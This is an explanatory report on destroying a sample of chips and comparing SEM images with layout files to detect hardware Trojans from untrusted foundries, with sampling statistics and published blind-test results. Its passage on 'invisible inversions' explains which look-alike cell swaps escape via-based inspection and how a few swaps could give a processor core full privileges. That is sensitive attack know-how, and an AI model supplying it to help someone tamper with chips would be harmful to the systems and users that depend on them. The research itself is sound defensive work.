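# Destroying a sample of chips to certify the rest: what the inspection and the statistics can show

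## Chips, lots and the reason for destroying a sample

Destructive inspection checks whether a factory built the chip its customer designed. A buyer takes a few chips from a delivery, strips each one down layer by layer, photographs the layers under an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the design. This ruins the chips, so the ones that go into equipment have never been inspected this way, and the buyer's confidence in them is inferred from the sample. How reliable that inference is depends on the microscopy and the sampling statistics, and a good deal on whether the feared fault would be accidental or deliberate.

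### From layout file to delivered lot

Most companies that design chips have them made by an outside factory, called a foundry, because few can afford their own. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost of a leading-edge plant at $15–20 billion by 2020.

Engineers first describe the circuit's behaviour in a specialised programming language. Software turns this description into a list of logic gates and their connections, then places the gates on a grid and routes wires between them. Most gates are standard cells, small ready-made blocks that recur many thousands of times on one chip. The transistors sit in the bottom layers and the wiring in metal layers stacked on top. The resulting layout file, usually in a format called GDSII, gives the shapes in every layer.

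A mask maker turns the file into masks, patterned plates that each print one layer of the circuit. The foundry exposes round silicon wafers through the masks, layer after layer, until each wafer carries many copies of the circuit, called dies. Technicians test the dies on the wafer with probes, saw the wafer apart, seal the dies in packages and test them again. The buyer receives the packaged chips in lots. A lot is a group of chips that the buyer receives or inspects together and accepts or rejects as a whole.

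*EVHA* (2022), an overview of machine vision for checking hardware, treats every party in the chip supply chain as a possible attacker: outside vendors of circuit designs, the system integrator, the foundry, the assembly and packaging house, the test facility and the end user. Some have more opportunity to tamper than others. The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) rated design and mask making as very high risk because people at those stages have direct access to the design data. It gave the same rating to the delivery of finished chips. It also described how unauthorised process changes and outright substitutions could occur inside the foundry. By then companies had moved nearly all assembly, and most testing, out of the United States.

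### Hardware Trojans and the tests that miss them

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuit that alters what the chip does. An altered chip is one that carries a Trojan. Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues note in *Hardware Security* that an attacker can use a Trojan to control, modify, disable or monitor a circuit's contents and communications. A Trojan usually has a trigger, which detects some condition, and a payload, which then does the damage, for instance by leaking a key or shutting the chip down. A foundry can build a Trojan by adding or removing components or wires, or by replacing little-used logic with its own.

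Trippel and colleagues point out that an attacker at the foundry is also constrained, and cannot enlarge the die to fit extra circuitry without the customer noticing. Moving existing circuits risks upsetting the chip's timing and delaying a production run that normally takes about three months. The attacker therefore looks for unused space. Designers can pack the layout more tightly, but when the team examined more than 60 layouts of three real designs, some of these defences did nothing, and others still left tens to thousands of distinct ways to fit an attack in.

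That means relying on checks of the finished chip. The cheapest is a functional test, which applies inputs and compares the outputs with the specification. Factories use this test to find manufacturing defects such as a broken wire. A Trojan whose trigger has not fired produces correct outputs, so the chip passes. Brookings (2016) warned that the trigger may then fire months or years later.

Trying every input is not a practical solution. *Hardware Trojan*, a set of university lecture slides by Tehranipoor, gives the example of an adder with 64 inputs and a carry, which has 2<sup>65</sup> input combinations. The slides round this down to 10<sup>18</sup> and assume 100 million tests a second, which gives 317 years. Without the rounding, it would take more than 11,000 years. An adder is also an easy case, because it has no memory. A trigger built around a counter responds to the history of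 inputs, so a tester could try every combination once and still not set it off.

Measuring a chip's power use or timing can reveal a Trojan that never activates during the test, because the extra gates draw current and slow signals down. But Trojan-free chips also vary in power use and timing, and this variation can hide a small Trojan.

### Comparing the chip with its file

Buyers who designed the chip themselves and distrust only the factory are better placed, because they have an exact description of what every layer should look like. Researchers call such a trusted file, or a trusted chip used the same way, a golden reference. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, uses this threat model for its inspection experiment, assuming that the foundry or the transport may be malicious and that every other step is free of Trojans.

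Physical comparison has a major advantage over functional testing because it can detect a Trojan without triggering it. An attacker who adds, deletes or swaps cells changes the silicon even if the Trojan never activates. The inspector does not need to guess the trigger or know what the payload does, because any difference from the design file is reason to investigate.

Inspecting a chip's transistors with a scanning electron microscope (SEM) destroys the chip. The inspector needs an SEM because the features in question can be tens of nanometres across, too small for visible light to resolve. An SEM images only what lies at or very near a surface, but the transistors are buried between the silicon beneath them and the metal wiring above, all inside a package. The inspector therefore has to grind, polish or etch away the covering material, an irreversible process called delayering. Some methods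 spare the chip, but according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), X-ray tomography has so far needed a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, and infrared imaging lacks the resolution. SEM inspection also takes expensive equipment and many operator hours, which would rule out inspecting every chip even if the chips survived.

The buyer has to compare the sampled chips against the layout file as it left the design house. Dorschel and colleagues consider attackers who intercept the file on its way to the foundry or break into the foundry's file storage. If such an attacker altered the file, the chips would match the foundry's copy perfectly.

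Even a flawless inspection cannot find a Trojan that was already in the trusted design, because the chip and the layout file then agree. According to Rostami and colleagues, a rogue employee on the design team could insert such a Trojan, or a vendor could sell a ready-made circuit block that contains one. Tehranipoor's slides include a table of the seven possible combinations of suspects among the block vendor, the chip developer and the foundry. Comparison with the layout file addresses the entire threat only in the one case where the foundry is the sole suspect. In three cases the foundry is trustworthy and the design is suspect, so the comparison does not help. In the remaining three, the foundry is suspect along with the vendor, the developer or both, so a clean result would clear the foundry but leave the design in doubt.

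Even a buyer who trusts the entire design team may depend on the foundry for part of the design. Foundries commonly supply the standard-cell libraries their customers use, and *LIB-TRAP* (2026) describes an attack that puts a Trojan inside such a cell. If the layout file already includes the altered cell's shapes, the reference contains the Trojan too.

Buyers of ordinary commercial chips usually have no layout file. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) observes that reading the images becomes subjective and error-prone without a trusted baseline.

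### Why the question is acute for military and nuclear systems

The best-known official statement of the problem is the 2005 report of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense. The board warned that as chip making moved abroad, adversaries could slip Trojans into the circuits of American weapons. It wrote that "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication" and that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a compromised chip.

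Destructive inspection is a form of reverse engineering, so the Defense Science Board was in effect dismissing it. The Board gave little support for this. The footnote to that passage leads to a single briefing slide from SEMATECH, an industry research consortium. The slide covers non-destructive testing and does not discuss taking a chip apart. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) later funded work on that question in its TRUST and IRIS programmes.

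Military buyers face several disadvantages. The board put the Pentagon's share of world chip demand at 1–2%, down from 7% in the 1970s, which gives it little influence over foundries. Some of its custom parts need only a few wafers over their production life, so every chip sent to the laboratory is a noticeable loss. The systems stay in service for decades, often on chips that were already close to obsolete when production began, and a hardware Trojan, unlike a software bug, cannot be patched. Suppliers can also tell where custom chips are going. The board thought commercial parts somewhat safer as long as suppliers could not tell which ones would end up in weapons, but the buyer is least likely to hold a layout file for those parts.

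In nuclear forces the number of units is smaller still, and a single failure could do far more harm, whether it disabled a weapon or cut the link to the people who command it. *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, noted that engineers are building more digital systems into nuclear weapons and that malicious actors could hack, corrupt or subvert them. For one class of part, the specially radiation-hardened electronics in its warheads, the United States avoids the foundry problem by making the chips itself. Government facilities at Sandia National Laboratories are the only source of these parts, though GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* raised doubts about how long the ageing plant can keep operating after 2025.

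Extending that solution to everything else looks unaffordable. According to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*, the Defense Science Board's *Cyber Supply Chain* (2017) rejected a Pentagon-owned foundry because of its cost and recommended a strategy for using commercial foundries that does not rely on trust alone. If the Pentagon buys from factories it does not fully trust, it needs a way to check what they deliver.

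It is much less clear how often anyone has carried out such an attack. Cohen (2007) told the House Armed Services Committee that studies by the Institute for Defense Analyses had found plausible instances in which the threats were real, but that these could not be described in public.

### Two questions and a running example

Suppose the buyer has a sound layout file, destroys a sample and finds nothing wrong. Two separate things could have let an altered chip through. It may have been in the sample without the inspector recognising it, or it may never have been in the sample. So there are two questions to ask of any clean result:

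- If an altered chip is inspected, is the alteration seen?
- If the inspected chips are clean, what follows for the others?

Better microscopes and better image analysis help with recognition. They do nothing about a chip that stayed in the box.

In this report, *N* is the number of chips in the lot, *n* the number destroyed, and *K* the number altered. The per-chip detection probability, *d*, is the chance that an inspector who examines an altered chip recognises it as altered. The buyer knows *N* and chooses *n*, but nobody on the buyer's side knows *K*. Researchers can estimate *d* by planting known alterations and seeing how many an inspector finds, although the estimate will vary with the kind of alteration.

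Rostami and colleagues define a related measure, the probability of detection, as the share of all the Trojans in a design that a technique finds. This is easy to confuse with *d*, which counts only whether an inspector recognises an altered chip as altered. An inspector who finds nine out of ten Trojans on one chip scores 90% by the first measure, but has certainly recognised the chip as altered. Rostami and colleagues pair their measure with the rate of false alarms. The same rate should be reported with *d*, since an inspector who condemned every chip would have a perfect *d* even though the inspection would be useless.

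In the running example, the buyer destroys 50 chips from a lot of 1,000, so *N* = 1,000, *n* = 50, and 950 chips go into service.

The first case is a Trojan in the masks that printed the whole lot, so *K* = 1,000. Every chip in the sample is then altered, and the result depends entirely on *d*. Fifty inspections also tell us less than they seem to, because all fifty chips carry the same change. If the microscope cannot show it on one chip, it will probably not show it on the rest.

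If only one chip in the lot is altered (*K* = 1), a random sample of 50 will include it one time in twenty. The other nineteen times, it goes into service with the remaining 949 chips, however good the microscope is, so a clean sample does not certify the uninspected chips.

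## How a sampled chip is taken apart and compared with its design

Each of the 50 sampled chips goes through much the same sequence. A technician opens the package, exposes a layer of the circuit and scans it with the SEM in small tiles. Software joins the tiles into one picture, aligns it with the layout file and searches for differences. If the buyer wants to see another layer, the technician strips off the one just scanned and repeats the process. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 papers on such work and found that errors in one step carry into the next. A badly polished layer gives a poor image, and most of the software that reads the images assumes they contain no errors.

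### Removing the package and the layers

Most chip packages are plastic, and laboratories usually dissolve them in acid. Before going further with an unfamiliar chip, they often cut one sample straight through to see how thick each layer is and what it is made of. Working out the method uses up that chip, so the buyer doesn't learn whether it was altered.

Delayering from the front starts at the top layer of wiring and works down. Technicians etch the material with liquids or gases, grind it with abrasives, or knock atoms off the surface with a beam of ions. Keeping the surface level is difficult because the layers are very thin compared with the width of the die. *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis* (Courbon, 2019) gives the thickness of a metal layer as a few hundred nanometres, while the die may be 10 mm across. If the polished surface tilts by one part in 50,000,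 one edge of the die is 200 nm lower than the other, which can be the full thickness of a layer, and the technician sees two different layers in one picture.

Another problem is knowing when to stop removing material. Residue left by stopping too early changes the brightness of the image and can collect electric charge under the beam, and going too far permanently erodes part of the layer. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results take several samples of the same chip. The risk also grows with the number of layers. *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node* (Patel, Baur and colleagues, 2021) describes a module with 24 layers: 11 of metal, 10 of vertical connectors, two of polysilicon and one of active silicon. Exposing them all required several polishing and etching methods.

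A technician who only wants to see the transistors, at the bottom of this stack, can remove the silicon from the back and leave the wiring in place. This avoids the need to remove metal and glass at the same rate, but a typical chip of the kind Courbon studied has 650–850 µm of silicon to remove. Puschner and colleagues milled most of it away and etched off the rest with choline hydroxide. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, describe thinning the silicon to 1–2 µm. Because a die changes curvature as it gets thinner, their polishing machine measured the surface and adjusted its path to follow it.

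Courbon himself reached the transistors from the front, using a much cruder method. He heated the chip on a hot plate, prised the die off with a knife and scraped away the copper balls connecting it to the package. A bath in hydrofluoric acid then dissolved all the wiring at once, in under ten minutes. The whole preparation took less than 40 minutes, cost a few dollars per chip and worked every time. It also removed the transistors' gates, leaving only the doped patches of silicon on either side of each gate, called the source and drain.

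### Imaging, stitching and alignment

An SEM moves its beam across the surface and records one brightness value for each pixel. The scanning time for a layer is roughly

*t* = *A* × *τ* / *p*<sup>2</sup>

where *A* is the area, *τ* the time the beam spends on each pixel (the dwell time) and *p* the width of a pixel. Halving the pixel width therefore quadruples the time.

Courbon scanned a 9.3 × 10.4 mm die with a dwell time of 1 µs. His settings imply pixels about 65 nm wide, for which the formula gives a scan time of a little over six hours. The scan took 8.5 hours overnight, partly because neighbouring tiles have to overlap, and produced about 4,500 tiles. The chip was made in a 45 nm process, so its smallest features were narrower than one pixel, but a standard cell was 29 pixels high and its outline was clear.

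Vashistha and colleagues measured how the settings affect the time for a much smaller die, 1.5 mm on each side. The pixel widths in the table follow from their tiles of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels.

| Dwell time per pixel | Tile 500 µm wide (244 nm pixels) | Tile 100 µm wide (49 nm pixels) | Tile 20 µm wide (10 nm pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µs | 54 seconds | 22.5 minutes | 9.4 hours |
| 3.2 µs | 2 minutes | 52 minutes | 21.7 hours |
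| 32 µs | 24 minutes | 10.75 hours | 11 days |

The finest of these scans would take almost 31 days at 100 µs per pixel, according to *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021). Spending longer on each pixel reduces noise but lets charge build up on the surface, which distorts the image. The fastest scans are too blurred to show alterations, and the slowest collect more detail than the comparison needs.

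Stitching software joins the tiles by matching the strips where they overlap. Small errors add up across thousands of tiles, and if the picture drifts by the width of one cell, the comparison matches each cell with its neighbour's entry in the layout file. Courbon found faults at the joins when he used the microscope maker's program. A separate alignment program fixed them in a few minutes. Puschner and colleagues got a stitched picture that was a slight trapezoid, so they could not fit it to the layout by shifting, turning and scaling alone. They also had to correct the perspective, after allowing for the mirror image produced by imaging the chip from the back.

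When an inspection covers several layers, software also has to align the images of those layers with one another. It finds matching points on neighbouring layers and warps the images until the vertical connectors, called vias, meet the wires above and below them.

### Comparing the picture with the file

The layout file gives the type and position of every standard cell. Puschner and colleagues used these positions to cut their picture of the chip into one small image per cell, then chose a check for each image based on what the file lists at that position.

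Some cells are fillers, which occupy gaps in the layout and contain no logic. A foundry that wants to add a gate may replace a filler with it. Only working cells have vias, so the software looked for vias wherever the design file showed a filler. Where the file showed a working cell, such as a NAND gate, the software compared the cell's image with a reference image of the same type. A poor match suggested that someone had swapped the cell for another. Some types look very similar, so the team also compared the pattern of vias. Dust or debris on a cell can trigger either check, and someone then has to look at the image to decide whether the cell was altered.

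Some real differences between a chip and its design are not Trojans. Vashistha and colleagues point out that foundries adjust layouts to raise the share of working chips, by rerouting wires, adding or removing contacts and sometimes moving or resizing a cell. The team assumes that the foundry will tell the designers about these changes. This means the buyer relies on the foundry, the party under suspicion, to explain the differences, and has to check that each declared change is harmless.

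### Three depths of inspection

The cheapest inspection compares a single layer of the chip with the layout, usually the active layer, which contains the transistors' sources and drains. According to Vashistha and colleagues, most published Trojan designs change this layer because new logic needs transistors.

Imaging only the active layer does not reveal changes confined to the wiring. An attacker could thin a power line so that it fails early, or connect existing gates differently, and the active layer would still match the design. Camouflaged cells, which designers invented to make chips harder to copy, create another gap in the check. A camouflaged NAND and a camouflaged NOR look the same in both the active layer and the first metal layer, and differ only in the contacts between those layers, so the check would miss a swap of one for the other.

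Comparing every layer with the layout closes these gaps, provided that every layer survives. If polishing ruins the fourth metal layer of one chip, the laboratory can use that layer from another chip, but the combined result is valid only if the two chips are identical. That is a fair assumption for a Trojan in the masks, but a poor one if the attacker altered only some chips, because the lost layer may be the one that was altered.

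Without a layout file, analysts have to recover the whole circuit by identifying every gate and tracing every wire. This gives them the netlist, a list of the gates and the connections between them. If they do not have the factory's cell library, they first have to work it out from patterns that recur in the images. Once they have the netlist, they must understand what the circuit does well enough to notice a part that should not be there. Mistakes are also harder to catch, because a misread wire may become part of the recovered circuit instead of showing up as a difference from the file that someone can check.

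Vashistha and colleagues say full recovery takes 50 to 100 chips and months of work, while their own one-layer method takes one chip and a matter of hours. They were promoting that method, so the comparison may favor it. In *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions*, Lippmann, Bette and colleagues report on a project to build a complete recovery process for chips at 40 nm and below. They demonstrated its interim stage on a design with experimental Trojans.

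Published research on physical inspection mostly covers older chips. Of the papers in Karadağ and colleagues' survey that state a manufacturing process, most deal with processes between 180 and 28 nm, which foundries introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers deal with 22 nm or below, and none with the newest type of transistor. Industry seems to be further along. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (2025), by DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues at an equipment maker and a defence contractor, describes delayering entire 10 nm chips from the back with a chemically assisted ion beam. The lack of published work on newer chips matters less to military buyers than it would to a phone maker, because many of the chips they use are old designs.

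### The fast single-layer methods

Until the mid-2010s, inspecting a chip for Trojans generally meant fully reverse engineering it. *A High Efficiency Hardware Trojan Detection Technique Based on Fast SEM Imaging* (Courbon, Loubet-Moundi and colleagues, 2015) proposed exposing and photographing only one layer. The microscope took several hundred images automatically, and software aligned them. If the inspector had a trusted chip to use as the golden reference, simple image processing could compare the pictures of the two chips. When the reference was a design file instead, pattern recognition software counted how often each standard cell appeared on the chip, and the inspector checked the counts against the file.

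Courbon's *From an overview of hardware reverse engineering techniques to the practical evaluation* (2018) describes a test pair from ETH Zurich, one genuine circuit and one with a Trojan that disabled the chip when a 32-bit counter reached a certain value. Courbon reports success on this and other circuits. The Trojan was built in silicon, unlike those in many later experiments, but a handful of successes gives little evidence of how often the method would miss one.

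He also suggested inspecting only dies that had already failed the factory's tests, so that the buyer would lose no working chips. But failed dies are not a random sample of the lot, and an attacker who can predict which dies will fail can keep the Trojan out of them.

In a 2019 paper, Courbon developed the method on a larger chip, which he estimated had several million standard cells. He ran the pattern recognition on 0.4% of the image. For checking a delivery, he recommended a file that lists each gate and its position but omits its internal layout, which the owner of the cell library may want to keep secret. He had no such file for the commercial chip he was studying, so he could only propose the comparison.

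Vashistha and colleagues followed in 2018 with the Trojan Scanner, which images the active layer from the back of the chip. They also had no layout for the smart-card chip they tested, so they used a slow, high-quality scan as the golden reference and faster scans to represent the suspect chip. They then edited the faster images to imitate Trojans, with changes such as swapping, resizing, adding and deleting gates.

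After filtering out noise and reducing both pictures to black and white, the software compared them with a measure called structural similarity. This measure compares a small window at the same place in each picture on average brightness, contrast, and how closely the light and dark areas line up, then combines the results into a score. A low score marks a possible alteration. The method found the edited areas, but noisier scans also produced false alarms, typically spots of a few pixels. The team removed these with another filter that erodes small marks, which could presumably also erase a real alteration if it were small enough.

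This shows that the software can find a change in a picture when the reference is a photograph of the same chip. A real inspection is harder. Even unaltered chips differ slightly from each other, and a photograph differs much more from a layout file because the file contains ideal shapes with sharp corners. The team listed comparison with the layout file as future work.

### Machine learning and the wiring

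A one-layer check mostly involves recognising cells. Inspecting the wiring as well requires segmentation, which means classifying each pixel as metal or background. Wires on a modern chip are so close together that noise can make two of them appear to touch. Laboratories usually deal with this by labelling some images from each layer by hand, training a model on them and using it to process the rest, but they have to repeat the work for the next chip.

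In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that repeated work. They retrained Segment Anything Model 2, a general image model from Meta, on SEM images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, made on processes from 200 to 20 nm. The training penalised false connections and false breaks as well as wrong pixels, because one stray pixel can join two wires and change the circuit, while a wire drawn slightly too wide is harmless.

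The team counted electrically significant errors: breaks, short circuits, wires the model missed and wires it detected where none existed. Without retraining, Meta's model had an error rate of 75.6%. After training on seven of the chips, its error rate was 0.72% on other images of those chips and 5.53% on the seven chips not used in training. The best earlier method they could reproduce had error rates of 4.44% and 22.25% on the same two sets. A final version of the model, trained on all 14 chips, had an error rate of 0.62%.

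The improvement on unfamiliar chips is large and should save a good deal of hand labelling. But these rates measure how well software reads wires and are not values of *d*; none of the tests involved finding a Trojan. A chip can have so many wires that even a rate below 1% could leave an inspector with thousands of apparent differences to check. A buyer who plans to inspect 50 chips of one design would do better to label some images of that design first, since the model is much more accurate on chips it has trained on.

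Training images are scarce because chip owners rarely allow anyone to publish them. Gehrmann and colleagues released their models but, for legal reasons, could not release their images. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) explores how several organisations could train a shared model without showing each other their images. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) uses artificial images instead.

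Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will still have to correct the software's output by hand. This forecast may be too pessimistic, because it is based partly on papers from 2018 and 2020, and image models have improved a lot since then. Their point about damaged samples is stronger, because no model can recover a wire from the picture if polishing has removed it.

### What an inspection costs

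Cost estimates differ enormously because they refer to different depths of inspection. Courbon's acid method needs a fume cupboard and a night on a microscope, which a laboratory can rent. In his 2018 slides, he prices a polishing machine for removing silicon from the back of a chip at £5,000. For recovering whole circuits, Karadağ and colleagues describe preparation and imaging equipment worth millions of dollars and skilled staff to run it. Gehrmann and colleagues say that preparing and imaging a chip for full recovery can take weeks to months and often produces hundreds of gigabytes of images.

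In the running example, if scanning one layer of a chip takes 8.5 hours, as it did for Courbon's chip, scanning one layer of all 50 chips would take 425 hours. That is about 18 days of continuous work on one microscope, which is slow but possible. If every chip had 24 layers and each took as long, the total would be about 14 months. The actual time could be much longer or shorter, because the upper layers have large features that scan quickly and the lower ones may need much finer pixels than Courbon used.

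Microscopes with many beams scan faster. ZEISS's *Speed revolution* describes a model with 91 parallel beams that images a square centimetre at 3.5 nm per pixel in about six hours. A single beam spending 1 µs on each pixel would need more than three months for the same area. Courbon estimated that such a machine would have cut his overnight scan to less than ten minutes. ZEISS now advertises the microscope for finding built-in backdoors, among other uses.

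At that speed, scanning one layer of 50 chips at Courbon's resolution would take about a working day, and preparing the samples would take longer than scanning them. Fine imaging of every layer is still slow. At six hours a layer, 24 layers of a one-centimetre chip take six days and, at the maker's rate of 1.5 terabytes an hour, produce over 200 terabytes of images. Fifty such chips would take about ten months. A buyer with one of these microscopes could reasonably check the active layer of all 50 chips and every layer of two or three, but *d* for a Trojan in the wiring would then be zero for most of the sample.

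## How often inspection misses an altered chip

A fair estimate of *d* requires a test in which the inspectors don't know where the planted alterations are, and such tests are rare. The most useful public one is a 2023 experiment in which Puschner and colleagues inspected four chips and then released the images. Dorschel and colleagues later used those images to look for alterations that this kind of inspection cannot detect.

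### A blind test on four chips

Thorben Moos, a member of the 2023 team, had designed several chips for his doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the researchers could not build Trojans into finished chips, so Moos edited the files instead. Where a chip had a NAND gate, for instance, the edited file might list a NOR gate of the same size. An inspector comparing the chip with the file would see the same kind of mismatch if the foundry had swapped the gate.

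A red team made ten of these edits per chip, at random positions, and a blue team then compared the chips with the edited files. Four of the edits on each chip imitated an added gate by listing a filler cell in the file where the chip had a working one. The other six imitated replacing one working cell with another. One slide from the team's talk reverses these two numbers, but the results table gives four and six. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the public record of the dataset by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, also gives four and six. The four chips had 3,410,580 cells between them, so the red team had changed about one cell in 85,000.

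| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
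| Running the detection software | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Replaced cells are harder to spot than added ones because the old and new cells both have vias. The 28 nm images were also noisy. At that size, according to Ruhr University Bochum, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers thought a clean room, a microscope designed for imaging chips and machine learning would all help.

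The software also raised 517 false alarms, 360 of them on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris affected 161 cells across the four chips. These numbers are tiny shares of the 3.4 million cells, but on the 28 nm chip, seven of the 367 cells the software flagged were real changes. A reviewer would have to dismiss about 51 cells for every real change and could easily dismiss a real one by mistake.

If each of the 50 chips in the running example produced 360 false alarms, the buyer would have 18,000 images to check, which would take 50 hours at ten seconds an image. A Trojan in the masks appears at the same position on every chip, whereas dust lands in different places, so the buyer could avoid most of this work by checking only the alarms that recur. This would be suitable only if the masks were the only concern, because it would ignore the evidence of a Trojan that the attacker had put in just one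 chip.

### From a square millimetre to a large processor

These were small chips. The team spent between 23 and 53 hours imaging each one, for an area of roughly 1 to 2 mm². A large AI processor can have a die of about 800 mm². At the rate for the 28 nm chip, one layer of such a die would take

36 hours ÷ 0.962 mm² × 800 mm² ≈ 30,000 hours

or nearly three and a half years on one microscope that never stopped. The rates for the other chips give anything from 10,000 hours (65 nm) to 40,000 hours (40 nm), so the choice of microscope settings evidently mattered as much as the manufacturing process.

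The estimate assumes that a buyer images the whole die with a single-beam microscope at the settings used in the experiment. It leaves out sample preparation. It may be somewhat too high, because the image of the 65 nm chip extended beyond the area the team examined for changes. If the same was true at 28 nm, the microscope covered more than 0.962 mm² in its 36 hours. But the newest AI processors have smaller features than a 28 nm chip and would need finer pixels. With pixels half as wide, the scan would take about 14 years.

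Scanning with coarser pixels is much faster. At the rate of Courbon's overnight scan, the 800 mm² die would take about 70 hours. But his 65 nm pixels are far too coarse to show the pattern of vias inside a 28 nm cell, so a buyer who scanned that quickly would not get the evidence that the blue team relied on.

Using more beams avoids this trade-off. ZEISS says its 91-beam microscope takes about three hours per square centimetre, half the six hours assumed in the earlier cost estimates for 50 chips. At that speed, an 800 mm² die would take about a day, provided the images were as good as those from a slower microscope. So 30,000 hours is a fair estimate for an ordinary university laboratory, but a well-funded buyer may be able to work faster.

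With imaging that fast, checking false alarms would take longer than imaging the chip. If false alarms occurred as often per square millimetre as on the 28 nm chip, the large die would produce about 300,000 of them. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than 800 hours to check them. Better analysis software would help this buyer more than a faster microscope.

### A second look at the same images

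Puschner and colleagues could not tell why the 28 nm chip had been harder to inspect, because its images were worse but its cells might also have looked more alike. A better microscope would fix the images but do little about similar-looking cells. Dorschel and colleagues set out to separate the two possible causes.

The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, which appear as bright spots in images taken from the back of the chip. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. Noise and dirt affect each example differently, so this removes most of the errors and leaves the pattern of the cell's design. The researchers checked the patterns by eye and had to correct fewer than one in ten.

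They then compared types of cell in pairs, using the score

*s* = vias that match ÷ all vias in the two patterns

where a matching pair of vias counts once. If two patterns have 16 different vias between them and 12 match, *s* is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the patterns are the same. The team compared only cells of equal width, because an attacker cannot fit a wider cell into the same space, and only cells that do different things, because swapping two that do the same thing would not change the circuit's logic.

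| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of two cell types | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Highest similarity | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairs with a score of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaced cells found by the new method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms with the new method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The team turned this comparison into a detection method that found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but at 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the method counted bright flaws in the images as vias. The older method compares whole pictures of cells and is less affected by such flaws, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two together.

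This second test was not blind. The 2023 paper included pictures of the changed cells, so the later team could check its results against them while developing the method. Finding all 24 changes is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been in a blind test, but it does show that the original images contained the information needed to find the three missed changes.

When a pair of cell types scores 1, their vias are in the same places, so no method that looks only at vias can tell them apart, even with a perfectly prepared chip and a noiseless image. Most of these pairs, and most of the very similar ones, are logical opposites, so for the same inputs one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. Dorschel and colleagues call them invisible inversions. The nine cell types in the five 28 nm pairs account for about 9,600 of the cells on that chip, which is less than 1% of the total but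 still gives an attacker many targets.

The researchers also measured how often they would miss a swap. They took the ten most similar pairs of cell types in each library, treated every cell of each type as a disguised cell of the other, and counted how many passed.

- At 90 nm, the new method missed almost nothing except swaps within the most similar pair, which it could not detect. The older picture comparison missed nearly all swaps in all ten pairs.
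- At 65 nm, it missed about a fifth of swaps or fewer in eight of the pairs, and about half in the other two.
- At 40 nm, no method could detect swaps within the most similar pair. The new method did better than the older ones on eight of the remaining nine.
- At 28 nm, it missed a very high share of swaps in the first five pairs and did much better from the sixth onwards.

These rates apply to the worst pairs in each library. Most pairs of cells look quite different, which helps explain why the blue team did so well against random edits.

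An attacker would choose cells for their effect, not at random. Dorschel and colleagues prepared altered layouts of a small processor core called Ibex to find out whether swapping look-alike cells was enough for a useful attack. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest level of access. None of the swaps required moving a wire. The team did not manufacture the altered chips, and used the 2023 images to judge what the swapped cells would look like.

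These Trojans are always active, so anyone who tested whether an ordinary program could reach protected memory would notice that something was wrong. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a Trojan with a hidden trigger would need many more swaps. If the attacker had to use less similar cells for some of them, each of those would give an inspector another chance to detect the Trojan.

The team also argues that the problem gets worse as features shrink, and predicts that this will continue. The evidence for a trend is thin, because the team studied only one library at each size and the average similarity is practically the same at 90, 65 and 40 nm. Only the 28 nm library stands out, and another 28 nm library might give a different result. An earlier study of a 55 nm library, which Dorschel and colleagues cite, found no two cells with indistinguishable via patterns. The results do show that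 the danger varies between libraries, so a designer should check the one in use.

### Keeping look-alike cells out of the design

The defence takes little effort. Before laying out the chip, the designer finds the pairs of cells that look alike and sets the design software to avoid both cells in each pair. The software can build the same logic from other cells.

The foundry still has the excluded cells and could put one into the chip, but the inspector can see the swap because no cell left in the genuine design looks like the replacement. For example, if the attacker puts an excluded inverter where the layout file lists a NAND gate, the via pattern will be visibly wrong.

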